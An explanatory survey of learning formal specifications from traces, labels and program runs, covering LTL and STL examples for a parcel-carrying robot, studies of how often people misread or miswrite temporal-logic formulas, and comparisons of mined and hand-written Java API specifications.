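# Learning formal specifications from demonstrations, feedback and natural language

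## What a formal specification is and how one can be learned

A formal specification is a precise statement of what a system may and must do. It divides the system's possible behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a computer can check which kind a given behaviour is. Engineers use formal specifications in railways, aerospace, communications and operating systems, mostly where a failure would be dangerous and testing alone would leave too many behaviours unchecked.

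Specifications are hard to write by hand, though. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe the work as tedious and error-prone, and the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck. Researchers have therefore developed programs that infer specifications from recorded runs of an existing system, demonstrations of a task, a person's yes-or-no answers, or requirements in plain English.

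### Describing what a system does

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office, and its user wants it to follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up again. The user has this intent whether or not anyone has written it down.

Stating the intent formally requires a way to write down what the robot does. A trace describes a run of the system, recorded or imagined, as a sequence of steps. Each step lists the basic yes-or-no facts that hold at that moment, which logicians call atomic propositions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example "The robot is in the lab". A labelling function takes the robot's full physical state and returns the propositions that are true in it. The trace omits everything else about the state. If no proposition mentions doors or windows, a state with the robot by the lab door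 gets the same label as one with the robot by the lab window, and no formula can distinguish the two states.

Two propositions, pickup and deliver, are enough for the parcel robot. In the three-step trace "pickup; idle; deliver", "idle" marks a step where neither proposition holds.

### Two formulas for one rule

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for rules about sequences of steps. It has the usual "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), plus operators that refer to time:

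- G p, "always": p holds at this step and at every later one.
- F p, "eventually": p holds at this step or at some later one.
- X p, "next": p holds at the following step.
- p U q, "until": q holds at this step or a later one, and p holds at every step before that.

A delivery job ends, so its traces are finite. The formula X p is false at the last step of a finite trace, whatever p is, because there is no next step. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses this finite-trace version of LTL, and the next two formulas come from its example of a service robot.

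A natural first attempt at the user's rule is

G(pickup → F deliver)

which means that whenever there is a pickup, there is a delivery at that step or later. Specification writers know this shape as the response pattern. A reference page on it, *Response Property Pattern*, gives as its typical use the requirement that a system grant a resource after a request for it. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, also list it among the very common kinds of specification.

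The response formula accepts the trace "pickup; pickup; deliver", because the delivery follows both pickups. But the user forbids this trace, because the robot picks up a second parcel while it still has the first.

The formula that matches the user's rule is longer:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

The one-at-a-time formula requires that after every pickup, starting from the next step, no further pickup happens until a delivery does. It rejects "pickup; pickup; deliver" because the robot picks up again at step two, before any delivery. It also rejects a trace with a single step at which pickup and deliver both hold. The response formula accepts that trace because F includes the current step.

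A specification is too weak if it accepts some unacceptable behaviour, as the response formula does for this user. It is too strict if it rejects some acceptable behaviour. For example, G(pickup → X deliver) requires a delivery at the next step after each pickup, so it rejects "pickup; idle; deliver", in which the robot spends a step crossing the corridor. The user has no objection to that behaviour. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones, so a specification that is too strict is unsound and one that is too weak is incomplete.

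Weak formulas also appear in published papers. Tumova and colleagues give their robot a long formula that, by their explanation, requires it to avoid an epoxy floor, among other things. The part for the floor is ¬G epoxy, or "the robot is not always on the epoxy". A robot that drives across the epoxy and off again satisfies it. Moving the "not" inside, to G ¬epoxy, gives the rule they describe.

Some requirements need numbers. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to real-valued signals such as distance or speed, with thresholds in place of atomic propositions and time limits attached to the operators. For the parcel robot one could write

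F[0,120] (dist(robot, desk) ≤ 0.5)

which says that within 120 seconds the robot comes within half a metre of the desk. STL also gives a measure of how comfortably a run satisfies a formula, called robustness. If the closest the robot gets to the desk in those two minutes is 0.3 metres, the robustness is 0.2; if it gets no closer than 0.9 metres, the robustness is −0.4 and the run violates the formula. The extra precision comes at a price, since somebody or something now has to choose the 0.5 and the 120.

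### Checking the system and checking the specification

Suppose the robot's software makes it collect two parcels on every round and then deliver. This behavior always satisfies the response formula, and a mathematical proof can confirm it, so the problem is in the specification rather than in the software's compliance with it.

Engineers call these two checks verification and validation. In NASA's handbook for systems engineers, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that the product does what its customers expect in the place where they will use it. NASA warns that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation. For formal specifications, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification itself, rather than the product, matches the intent.

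An example from aviation shows why validation matters. Sogokon and colleagues describe an earlier project that translated three passages from Britain's Rules of the Air, a text of some 15,000 words, into temporal logic. One passage requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The researchers then used an automatic tool to verify a model of an unmanned aircraft against the formulas. Sogokon and colleagues point out that the result depends critically on whether the formulas mean the same as the English passages and whether the model resembles the real aircraft. The tool cannot check either of these. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) warn that there are no safeguards if a user misunderstands a formula, and that the tool will enforce the formula as written.

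Validation is difficult because there is usually nothing to compare the formula with. Even the one-at-a-time formula has consequences that the parcel robot's user may not have thought about. For example, a robot that stands still all day satisfies it, because the formula requires a delivery only after a pickup. Only the user can say whether that is a fault. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is anything that could reliably give the right answer.

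### What a learner has to do

The learner is given evidence and a hypothesis class, which is the set of formulas it searches. The evidence may consist of traces, demonstrations, program code or English text. The learner must return a formula from the class that fits the evidence.

The meaning of "fits" is clearest for labelled traces. Neider and Roy define the standard version of the task, in which the learner gets a set P of accepted traces and a set N of rejected ones and must return the smallest formula consistent with them. A formula is consistent if every trace in P satisfies it and no trace in N does. English text has no such mechanical test, and whether a formula fits a sentence is a matter of interpretation.

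Even in the clear case, fitting the evidence is not always enough to identify the intended formula. Suppose the user of the parcel robot has labelled four short traces, shown in the first four rows below. The candidate formulas are the response formula, the one-at-a-time formula, and GF deliver ("always, eventually, a delivery"), which holds on a finite trace exactly when the last step is a delivery.

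| Trace | User's label | G(pickup → F deliver) | G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) | GF deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickup; deliver | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| pickup; idle; deliver | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| pickup | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| pickup; deliver; pickup | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| pickup; pickup; deliver | none yet | accept | reject | accept |
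| pickup; deliver; idle | none yet | accept | accept | reject |

All three formulas fit all four labels, but the last two rows show that no two of them mean the same thing. Choosing between them therefore requires a criterion beyond the data, which in the standard version of the task is a preference for small formulas. Counting operators and propositions as Roy and Huang do, with a negated proposition as a single item, GF deliver has size three, the response formula five and the one-at-a-time formula seven. No formula of size one or two fits the four traces, so a learner that prefers small formulas will return GF deliver or another formula of size three, and either is a correct solution to the task. For this user, though, GF deliver is both too weak, because it accepts "pickup; pickup; deliver", and too strict, because it rejects a robot that makes its delivery and then rests.

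Dropping the preference for small formulas would make matters worse. Neider and Roy explain that without a limit on size the problem becomes trivial. A learner can write a small formula for the first difference between each accepted trace and each rejected trace, then combine enough of these with "and" and "or" to fit the examples perfectly. The resulting formula only encodes the examples and gives no general rule. When all the examples are acceptable, the preference for small formulas fails in another way, because the smallest formula that fits is "true", which accepts everything. One remedy is to prefer the most specific formula up to a given size, but the designer of the learner has to make this choice too, since the data do not determine it.

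More labels help. The fifth trace in the table is a distinguishing trace, one that some candidates accept and others reject. If the user rejects it, only the one-at-a-time formula remains of the three. In a run with a simulated user, Roy and Huang's learner uses the same trace to discard a formula that is too weak. But *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) proves that most fragments of LTL contain formulas that no finite set of labelled finite traces can single out. The paper's simplest case, applied to the robot, compares "a delivery happens eventually" with "a delivery happens within n steps". For any finite set of finite traces, if n is larger than the length of the longest trace, the two formulas agree on every trace in the set.

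Restricting the class of allowed formulas makes learning possible. ten Cate and colleagues show that three labelled traces uniquely identify the formula p ∧ Xp ("p now and p at the next step") if the only operators allowed are "and" and "next". The traces are no longer enough if "or" is also allowed, because they also fit "p now and next, or else q". The proposition q does not appear in any of the three traces, so they cannot rule this formula out.

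### Four places where error can enter

A person who writes a formula by hand can get it wrong. A learned formula can also be wrong, and the fault may lie in the atomic propositions, the evidence, the hypothesis class with its preferences, or the person's check of the result.

A person usually chooses the atomic propositions before learning starts. If the propositions pickup and deliver do not record which parcel the robot is handling, then a robot that picks up Anna's parcel and delivers Ben's has followed the rule, and no amount of data will produce a formula that distinguishes this from a correct delivery. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) studies this problem in general and finds that the exact set of propositions affects which tasks a formula can express at all, sometimes in counter-intuitive ways. The labelling function can also be wrong. For example,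 a sensor that registers a pickup whenever the gripper closes will register one even when the gripper is empty.

Evidence can be wrong or missing. If a user carelessly approves "pickup; pickup; deliver", a learner that treats every label as correct will rule out the correct formula. Some learners therefore tolerate a few errors and minimise the share of examples that the formula gets wrong. This is the number of traces the user accepted but the formula rejects, plus the number the user rejected but the formula accepts, divided by the total. But if the user has labelled a hundred traces and only one shows a double pickup, the response formula gets the other 99 right, and a learner that allows one error in a hundred may dismiss the only informative example as noise.

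Missing evidence is harder to notice. Neider and Roy note that in safety-critical fields such as autonomous driving and medical devices, collecting examples of bad behaviour may be infeasible or may endanger people. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) infers specifications for programs from their tests, then checks each candidate against the program, within certain bounds, and against every behaviour seen in the tests. It treats a formula that passes both checks as "a validated candidate, not as a complete specification", because the checks do not establish that the formula is precise about behaviour nobody observed. "Validated" here means something narrower than agreement with the intent.

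The hypothesis class and its preferences reflect the designer's guess about what people tend to want. If the class contains only response formulas, the learner cannot return the one-at-a-time formula, whatever the user answers. A learner may also use hints from the user to narrow the class. Correct hints reduce the number of questions it needs to ask, but a wrong hint can exclude the correct formula. When the correct formula is missing from the class, the error is easy to overlook because the learner's output still fits all the evidence.

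The last step is for a person to check the result, which should catch earlier mistakes. This often means showing someone a formula and asking if it looks right. There is good reason to doubt that this works. When Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked people to judge whether STL specifications would do their job, the answers were right only 45% of the time. Other checks don't need a person. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats machine-generated specifications as untrusted and tests them by expressing the same task in two structurally different formal languages and looking for disagreement. Disagreement suggests an error, but agreement is weaker evidence that the specification is right, since both versions may rest on the same misreading of the task.

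People in the field disagree about whether learning reduces specification error. Optimists think it does, because most people can tell whether a robot may pick up a second parcel before it delivers the first, but far fewer can write a correct formula with an "until" nested inside a "next". If a method asks people only for the judgements they are good at and leaves the logic to a machine, fewer specifications should be wrong. Sceptics think learning replaces errors in writing the formula by hand with errors from a wrong label, a missing example, a badly chosen proposition or a preference for short formulas. These may be harder to find because the finished formula looks just as authoritative.

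Deciding between these answers requires evidence from outside the method under test. Tests with a simulated user who knows the target formula and never mislabels a trace can show that a learner's search works, but not how the learner performs when the user is tired and not quite sure what they want. Roy and Huang used a simulated user and leave human users and noisy labels to future work.

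## How often people write and read formulas wrongly

Whether learned specifications are an improvement depends partly on how well people write and read formulas themselves. Several research groups have measured this by asking people to write, describe or check formulas. Many participants had studied temporal logic, and some did research on it, but they still made a lot of mistakes.

### Writing formulas, describing them and judging traces

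Greenman and colleagues began their work after two of them went to a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that nobody noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic. The researchers wondered how common this was and designed three kinds of question, in which people had to write a formula for an English sentence, as the author of a specification does, describe a formula in English, as a reviewer does, or judge whether a given trace satisfies a given formula.

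In 2020, 90 students on a logic course at an American university wrote questions for each other and answered them. The questions that had produced the most revealing errors went to 57 students on the same course in 2021, and a selection then went to 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods. In 2022, 11 more students answered similar questions while explaining their reasoning aloud. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

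Writing formulas was the hardest task. The students got 47% of their formulas wrong in both 2021 and 2022, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When they described formulas in English, the students got 23% wrong in 2021 and 24% in 2022, and the researchers got 15% wrong.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested five more groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. One group was made up of attendees at a research symposium on temporal logic over finite traces, and possibly some of their colleagues. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

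| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a course about autonomous agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

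The groups answered different sets of questions, so the table cannot show that the symposium respondents were worse than the students above them. But all five groups did best at judging traces and worst at writing formulas. Part of that gap comes from guessing, since a guess at a yes-or-no question about a trace is right half the time, while a guess at a formula is almost never right. Guessing cannot explain the whole gap, because the better-prepared groups were nearly perfect at judging traces and still got between a fifth and a third of their formulas wrong.

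### The commonest mistakes

The error that turned up most often in written formulas was a missing "always". For the parcel robot, it would turn the response formula G(pickup → F deliver) into

pickup → F deliver

Without the G, the formula is only about the first step. A robot that waits for one step, picks up a parcel and never delivers it satisfies the formula, because there was no pickup at the start. Greenman and colleagues counted 47 errors of this type in the 57 students' formulas, where an "always" was missing from the whole formula or from part of it. Every writing question in every later round had at least one such error.

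More recent data show the same pattern. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that drills people in LTL with multiple-choice questions. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Confusion over a missing "always" accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other misconception.

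A subtler mistake concerns the word "eventually". Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula that means "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". One of the researchers answered

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

which seems to say that at some point the red light comes on and from the next step it stays off for good. Consider the trace "off; red; off; red; off", where the last step repeats forever. The light is on twice, so the formula should reject the trace. But F only needs one step at which the part in brackets is true, and the fourth step will do: the light is on there and never comes on again. The formula says nothing about what happened before that step, so it accepts the trace and is too weak.

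The person who wrote it probably took "eventually" to mean "the first time this happens". Four of the researchers' answers rested on that assumption, and 15 students made the same error. Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. In slides about the tutoring website, Prasad and colleagues give a correct formula for a blue light, which for the red one becomes

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

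The "until" requires the light to be off before the step in question, so that step has to be the first one with the light on, which is step two in the example trace. The light comes on again at step four, so the formula rejects the trace.

Another wrong answer to the same question was

(¬red U red) ∧ F(red → X G ¬red)

Greenman and colleagues explain that its two halves can refer to different moments at which the light is on, with anything in between. The formula is weaker than they say, which shows that even specialists writing about errors in LTL can misjudge what a wrong formula allows. An "if … then" is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any step with the light off satisfies the second half. The formula therefore accepts a light that is off at first, comes on at the second step and never goes off again.

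People also misread "until". Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 gave descriptions of p U q that left out that q must happen. The word is less strict in everyday English, where someone who promises to wait until the bus comes has not promised that the bus will come. A reader who makes this mistake would wrongly think that the one-at-a-time formula, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), allows the robot to pick up a parcel and keep it forever.

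### Other notations

LTL may be a bad notation for people. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, an experiment with 215 computer science students in Vienna. The students had to formalise rules from banking, hospitals and building work. One rule required a certified renovator to be present during any cleaning from the discovery of lead contamination until the end of the renovation. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three notations: LTL, a language for querying streams of events, or a set of ready-made patterns with names such as "a precedes b" and "a leads-to b". Students received training material a week ahead and could bring it to the experiment.

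Three of the researchers graded each answer for how much of the rule's meaning it captured. Bachelor's students averaged 28% with LTL, 38% with the event language and 50% with the patterns. Master's students averaged 31%, 50% and 47%, and students with at least a year of work experience averaged 31%, 44% and 49%. These are average marks, not shares of correct formulas, so they can't be compared with the error rates above. Scores depended heavily on the notation, but even with the patterns, which spare people from writing temporal operators, the average answer missed about half of the rule's meaning.

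Czepa and colleagues make a mistake themselves when they explain the difference between correct syntax and correct meaning. They give ¬activity2 U activity1 as a correct formula for the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened", but "until" (U) requires its second part to happen. The formula therefore rejects a run in which neither activity takes place, although the English rule allows it.

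Students have done better at reading Z, a notation that describes a system's data and operations. Siu and colleagues cite an experiment in which students on a specification course interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time. Accuracy fell on questions that needed more than recalling symbols, to 79% for logical implications and 63% for incomplete operations.

### The claim that formulas are readable

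Users of a learned specification do not have to write it, so the error rates for writing may not matter much. They only have to read the formula and notice if it is wrong. Many researchers who build specification learners present this as an advantage over neural networks, and call their output "interpretable" or "transparent". Their reasoning has some force, because each symbol in a formula has a defined meaning, anyone who knows the logic can translate the formula into English, and a short formula fits on one line. A neural network has a huge number of parameters without defined meanings.

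Siu and colleagues looked for evidence behind the claim. They searched a database of scientific publications for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited social science research to support their methods. None built those findings into an algorithm, and none asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the formulas.

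Some of the formulas are not easy to read. Siu and colleagues quote one "simple case" from the literature on learned specifications, which combines three conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The first is

G[470,491] (z < 1.69)

Anyone who knows STL can translate a clause such as "from time 470 to time 491, z stays below 1.69", but it is much harder to say whether a system that obeys the whole formula will do what its user wants.

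### A test with a game of capture the flag

To test that harder skill, Siu and colleagues invented a grid game in which a blue team has to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red players, who never move. In each case, participants saw a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win. If not, they had to say whether the problem was that no plan could satisfy it or that some plan that did would lose. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

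The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Before the test, participants learned the rules and the notation and did practice questions with feedback. They also earned money for each correct answer.

Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three options would give about 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored slightly above the participants' average, at about 50%.

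Participants tended to prefer English text, and several said it helped to have the symbols spelled out, but neither text nor decision trees produced significantly better answers than raw formulas. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the errors. The researchers also found no significant effect of complexity, which they measured by the number of symbols and the depth of nesting. However, there was a slight trend towards more errors on more complex specifications, and all of the specifications were fairly short, so the experiment does not rule out that longer specifications lead to more errors.

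Accuracy did depend on whether the specification was valid. More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That strategy works badly for specifications that are too weak, because they usually allow good plans as well as bad ones. The researchers then reanalysed the trace questions of Greenman and colleagues and saw signs of a similar bias. The participants in that study did well overall, but they had more trouble with traces that broke the formula than with traces that satisfied it.

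People who said they knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. The 13 participants who rated themselves most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a specification is right. Among the other 49, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

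### Asking people to show their work

One could object that participants just looked at the formulas and did not think hard enough about what they allowed. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make them think harder. They borrowed a method from teaching called active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. (In machine learning the same term means that the learning program chooses its own questions.)

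The new game was simpler. A blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of the red players, who again stood still. Participants decided whether each of ten specifications guaranteed a win. With two possible answers, guessing would give 50% accuracy.

A control group answered directly. The two active-learning groups first had to draw paths for the blue player on the grid. To answer "valid", they had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one losing path that satisfied it, which proves that the specification does not guarantee a win. In one of these groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification. The other group got no feedback.

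The researchers excluded 12 of the 55 participants from the main analysis, four because they had been thinking aloud and eight because they had effectively given up.

| Condition | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

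All three groups did better than chance, but the differences in accuracy between them were not statistically significant. People who drew paths took about twice as long, with little or no gain in accuracy. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Even taken at face value, 67% accuracy would mean that a third of the judgements were wrong. The rise from 45% in the earlier experiment does not show progress either, because the earlier participants chose among three answers.

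Feedback did change how people worked. The software rejected 108 of the 506 paths they submitted, so they found out when they had misunderstood a constraint. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the formula. Feedback may also have made the work less frustrating. Of the 14 people who complained of confusion or frustration, eight had drawn paths without feedback and only one had drawn them with it.

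The paths people drew help explain why the exercise improved accuracy so little. In the group without feedback, when a specification was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. When it was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have done so. This makes sense because someone can draw three winning paths that satisfy a weak specification and conclude that it is valid, without checking whether every path that satisfies it wins.

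One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant only had to check whether the robot could fail to reach the target in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that future experiments train people to look for such cases, or recruit people whose jobs already require it, such as lawyers and compliance officers. They also suggest that software could find these cases, for example by generating paths with very low robustness, which only just satisfy the formula.

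### What follows for learned specifications

A person's approval of a learned formula does not validate it. If people approve most specifications, good or bad, their approval carries little information. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people were worst at spotting specifications that were too weak. Translating the formula into English does not solve the problem, because someone reading an accurate translation may still have to work out what the rule permits in every possible situation.

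Some limits of these experiments make people look worse than they might be in practice. Participants judged an unfamiliar grid game after a short introduction, while an engineer may have known a system for years. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their percentages directly to real robots. Their definition of validity is also demanding, because a specification is valid only if it guarantees victory by itself. A sensible partial rule such as "stay away from the red players" would be invalid, since a team could obey it by standing still in a safe corner and never get the flag. Engineers usually write many partial rules and check them together.

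In other ways the experiments were easier than real work. Participants knew exactly what the goal was, whereas real users may not have decided what they want. The definition of validity also does not exclude most specifications that are too strict. One that rules out nearly every winning plan still counts as valid if all the plans it allows are winning, so the experiments do not show how well people notice excessive strictness.

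The bias towards answering "valid" also needs more testing. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of whether a specification was valid, so the bias may depend on the design of the task. They found no effect of experience with formal methods either, but only seven participants claimed to have much experience.

Greenman and colleagues gave their participants no tool for running a formula to see what it accepts, and they acknowledge that one might have reduced the errors. They add that checking a system against a formula will not expose a mistake if both are wrong in the same way.

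A more promising option is to change what people look at. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is right, or showing a specification together with examples of the behaviour it allows. Some learning methods hide the formula, so that a user judges only traces or a developer judges only tests. The results on trace questions give some reason to think that people would make fewer mistakes this way, provided that they are shown the right traces.

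## Rules of use mined from running programs

Specification mining infers likely specifications from the code or recorded behaviour of an existing system, usually a program. Both sources are plentiful, and nobody has to write a formula or label a trace. But the learner has no separate statement of what the program is for, so it can infer only as much of the intent as the programmers managed to put into the program.

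### From recorded calls to an automaton

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced the approach for application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of functions that libraries offer to other programs. An API usually has rules about the order of calls. The paper's main example is the socket interface, which a server uses to communicate with clients over a network. The server creates a socket, binds it to an address and starts listening. It then accepts connections one after another, reads and writes on each before closing it, and closes the original socket at the end. The example program usually does this, but under a rare condition it returns while serving a client and never closes the original socket.

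Mining starts with a tracer, which replaces each API function with a version that does the same job and also writes its arguments and return value to a file. The trace is like the parcel robot's, but it records function calls instead of pickups and deliveries.

A long trace mixes unrelated calls, so another tool links calls through the values they share. If `socket` returns the number 7 and `bind` receives 7, then `bind` depends on `socket`. The tool cannot infer which values matter, so an expert has to list, once for each API, which arguments and return values can change an object's state and which depend on that state.

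An extractor then cuts the trace into short scenarios. The user chooses a type of call, such as `accept`, as a seed, and the extractor collects a limited number of related calls around each occurrence. It replaces the concrete numbers with standard names and puts independent calls into a standard order, so that two clients the server handled the same way produce the same sequence of symbols.

Finally, a learner turns the sequences into a finite automaton, a network of states joined by labelled arrows. The automaton accepts any sequence that traces a path along the arrows from the start to the end. The learner begins with a tree of all the observed sequences and merges two states when the next few calls are about as likely from one as from the other. Merging can create loops, so an automaton learned from servers that read two, three and five times may allow any number of reads.

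The learner has to guess how far to generalise. Ammons and colleagues cite a theorem by E Mark Gold, which implies that no learner can identify every possible automaton from correct sequences alone, however many it is given. The miner therefore uses frequencies to estimate how likely a run is to use each arrow, and deletes the unlikely arrows. Raw counts of each arrow's use would not work, because a run leaves the start only once but may go round a loop thousands of times.

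This deletion depends on the assumption that "Common behavior is correct behavior", as the researchers put it on their project's web page, *Specification Mining*. A working program has presumably passed some tests, so most of its runs should use the API correctly. In the socket example, runs that close the original socket should far outnumber runs that do not, and the mined automaton will then require the final `close`. A verification tool could find the rare bug by checking every path through the program against the automaton.

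### The test on X11 programs

Ammons and colleagues tried the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system. They chose the mechanism behind cut and paste because a manual already gave its rules in English. One rule is that a program claiming ownership of the current selection must pass on the timestamp of the event, such as a mouse click, that triggered the claim. One of the researchers cut and pasted in each program for a few minutes.

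When the researchers trained the miner on all the programs, it did not find the rule. There were few traces, and several of them broke the rule. The researchers then brought in an expert and added one program at a time. They mined a specification from the first trace and tested the next trace against it. If the trace passed, they added it to the training set. If it failed, the expert decided whether the program had broken the rule or the specification was too strict, and the trace was added only if the specification was too strict.

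Of the 15 traces after the first, only four passed. The expert examined the other eleven and found that six were correct but had been rejected because the specification was too strict. Two revealed bugs. The last three broke the rule harmlessly, because the programs used the mechanism for their own communication and not for cut and paste. These cases showed that the manual did not make clear that the rule has exceptions. The final automaton had six states and nine arrows and matched the English rule closely.

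This shows that mining can help an expert, but it is weak evidence for mining without one. The expert could sort the traces because the manual gave the rule. Without a manual, someone would have had to decide whether five of the 16 programs were wrong or the other 11 merely shared a habit. The expert also trimmed the automaton by hand, because the training set was too small for the automatic deletion step. The expert and the automatic step disagreed about five of the untrimmed automaton's 27 states.

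### Facts about values

Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, learns a different type of specification. It looks for invariants, which are facts about a program's variables that always hold at a particular point, such as "x is less than y" at the start of a procedure. Daikon generates many candidates from templates, checks them as the program runs and discards any that turn out to be false. It reports the rest as likely invariants.

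Suppose a procedure averages the marks of a school class, and all the test classes have between 20 and 30 pupils. No run contradicts "the list is not empty" or "the list has at least 20 entries", so both survive. The first is probably a real requirement, because an average of nothing is undefined, but the second reflects only the choice of test classes. Conversely, a single buggy call with an empty list would eliminate the requirement that the list not be empty.

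Many of the survivors are also of little use. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) note in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* that tools of this type often produce trivial invariants, such as the fact that an input exists, and struggle with more complex properties.

### Mined and hand-written rules on the same projects

*How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) compared mined specifications with hand-written ones for the standard Java API, which the X11 test had not done. It used 182 specifications that other researchers had written by formalising sentences in the official documentation about what a programmer "must" or "should" do, and 17 that Pradel and colleagues had mined from large traces. The tool JavaMOP monitored 200 open-source projects while their tests ran, and reported a violation whenever a project's calls broke a specification.

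A violation may be a bug in the project or a false alarm. The researchers inspected 652 violations of the hand-written specifications and a random sample of 200 violations of the mined ones. When they thought they had found a bug, they usually sent the project's developers a proposed fix. This took about 1,200 hours. They reported 95 bugs, and developers had accepted or fixed 74 of them by the time of the paper. A longer version, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, 2019), reports 76 accepted or fixed and gives the following breakdown.

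| | Hand-written | Mined |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Specifications that led to a bug | 11 | 3 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate | 82.81% | 97.89% |

The false-alarm rate excludes violations that were too hard to classify. Three of the four bugs found with mined specifications had already been found with hand-written ones. In the fourth, a program removed the first element of a list without checking whether the list was empty.

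The study bears on whether learning reduces specification error because it tested mined and hand-written specifications on the same projects, with the same monitoring tool and the same reviewers. The mined specifications did worse, but the hand-written ones also did badly, since more than four in five of their violations were false alarms. Such tests are unusual. Legunsen and colleagues surveyed 17 papers on mining and found that seven gave a false-alarm rate, ranging from 0% to 73.9%, and only two had confirmed bugs with developers.

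Both sets contained nearly the same rule for iterators, which step through a collection one element at a time. The rule requires a program to call `hasNext()` to check that another element exists before it calls `next()` to fetch it. Many programs check in some other way, such as testing that the list's size is above zero, and so violate the rule without misusing the iterator. Both versions are therefore too strict, with false-alarm rates of 97.40% for the hand-written one and 98.06% for the mined one. The mined version also forbids the harmless practice of calling `hasNext()` several times in a row.

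### Why the comparison is imperfect

All 17 mined specifications came from one research group, which had mined 223. Legunsen and colleagues dropped the other 206 after a brief inspection. Some were too big to understand, some dealt with graphics libraries that few of the projects used, and others imposed an order on unrelated calls. Specifications from a different miner might have done better, but the full set of 223 would probably have done worse.

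Selection also favored the hand-written specifications. The researchers did not inspect violations of 21 specifications that they considered broken, incapable of finding bugs or certain to raise false alarms. These 21 produced more than 4,700 violations in the projects' own tests. If all of these were false alarms, the false-alarm rate for the hand-written specifications would rise to about 98%, the same as for the mined ones.

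Among the specifications that revealed at least one bug, Legunsen and colleagues still report a gap, with false-alarm rates of 45.51% for the hand-written specifications and 96.69% for the mined ones. The first figure is the average of the 11 hand-written specifications' separate rates, but the second pools all the violations of the three mined specifications. Pooling the violations in both cases narrows the gap to 69% against 97%.

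A high false-alarm rate does not always mean that a specification is wrong. About a fifth of the false alarms for hand-written specifications came from two rules against pointless attempts to close an output stream. The rules correctly detected these calls, but the calls were harmless. Specifications that are too weak hardly show up in the study, because they raise few alarms of any kind. The tests found no violations of 119 of the hand-written specifications, and they cannot show whether the projects were correct in those respects or the specifications were too weak.

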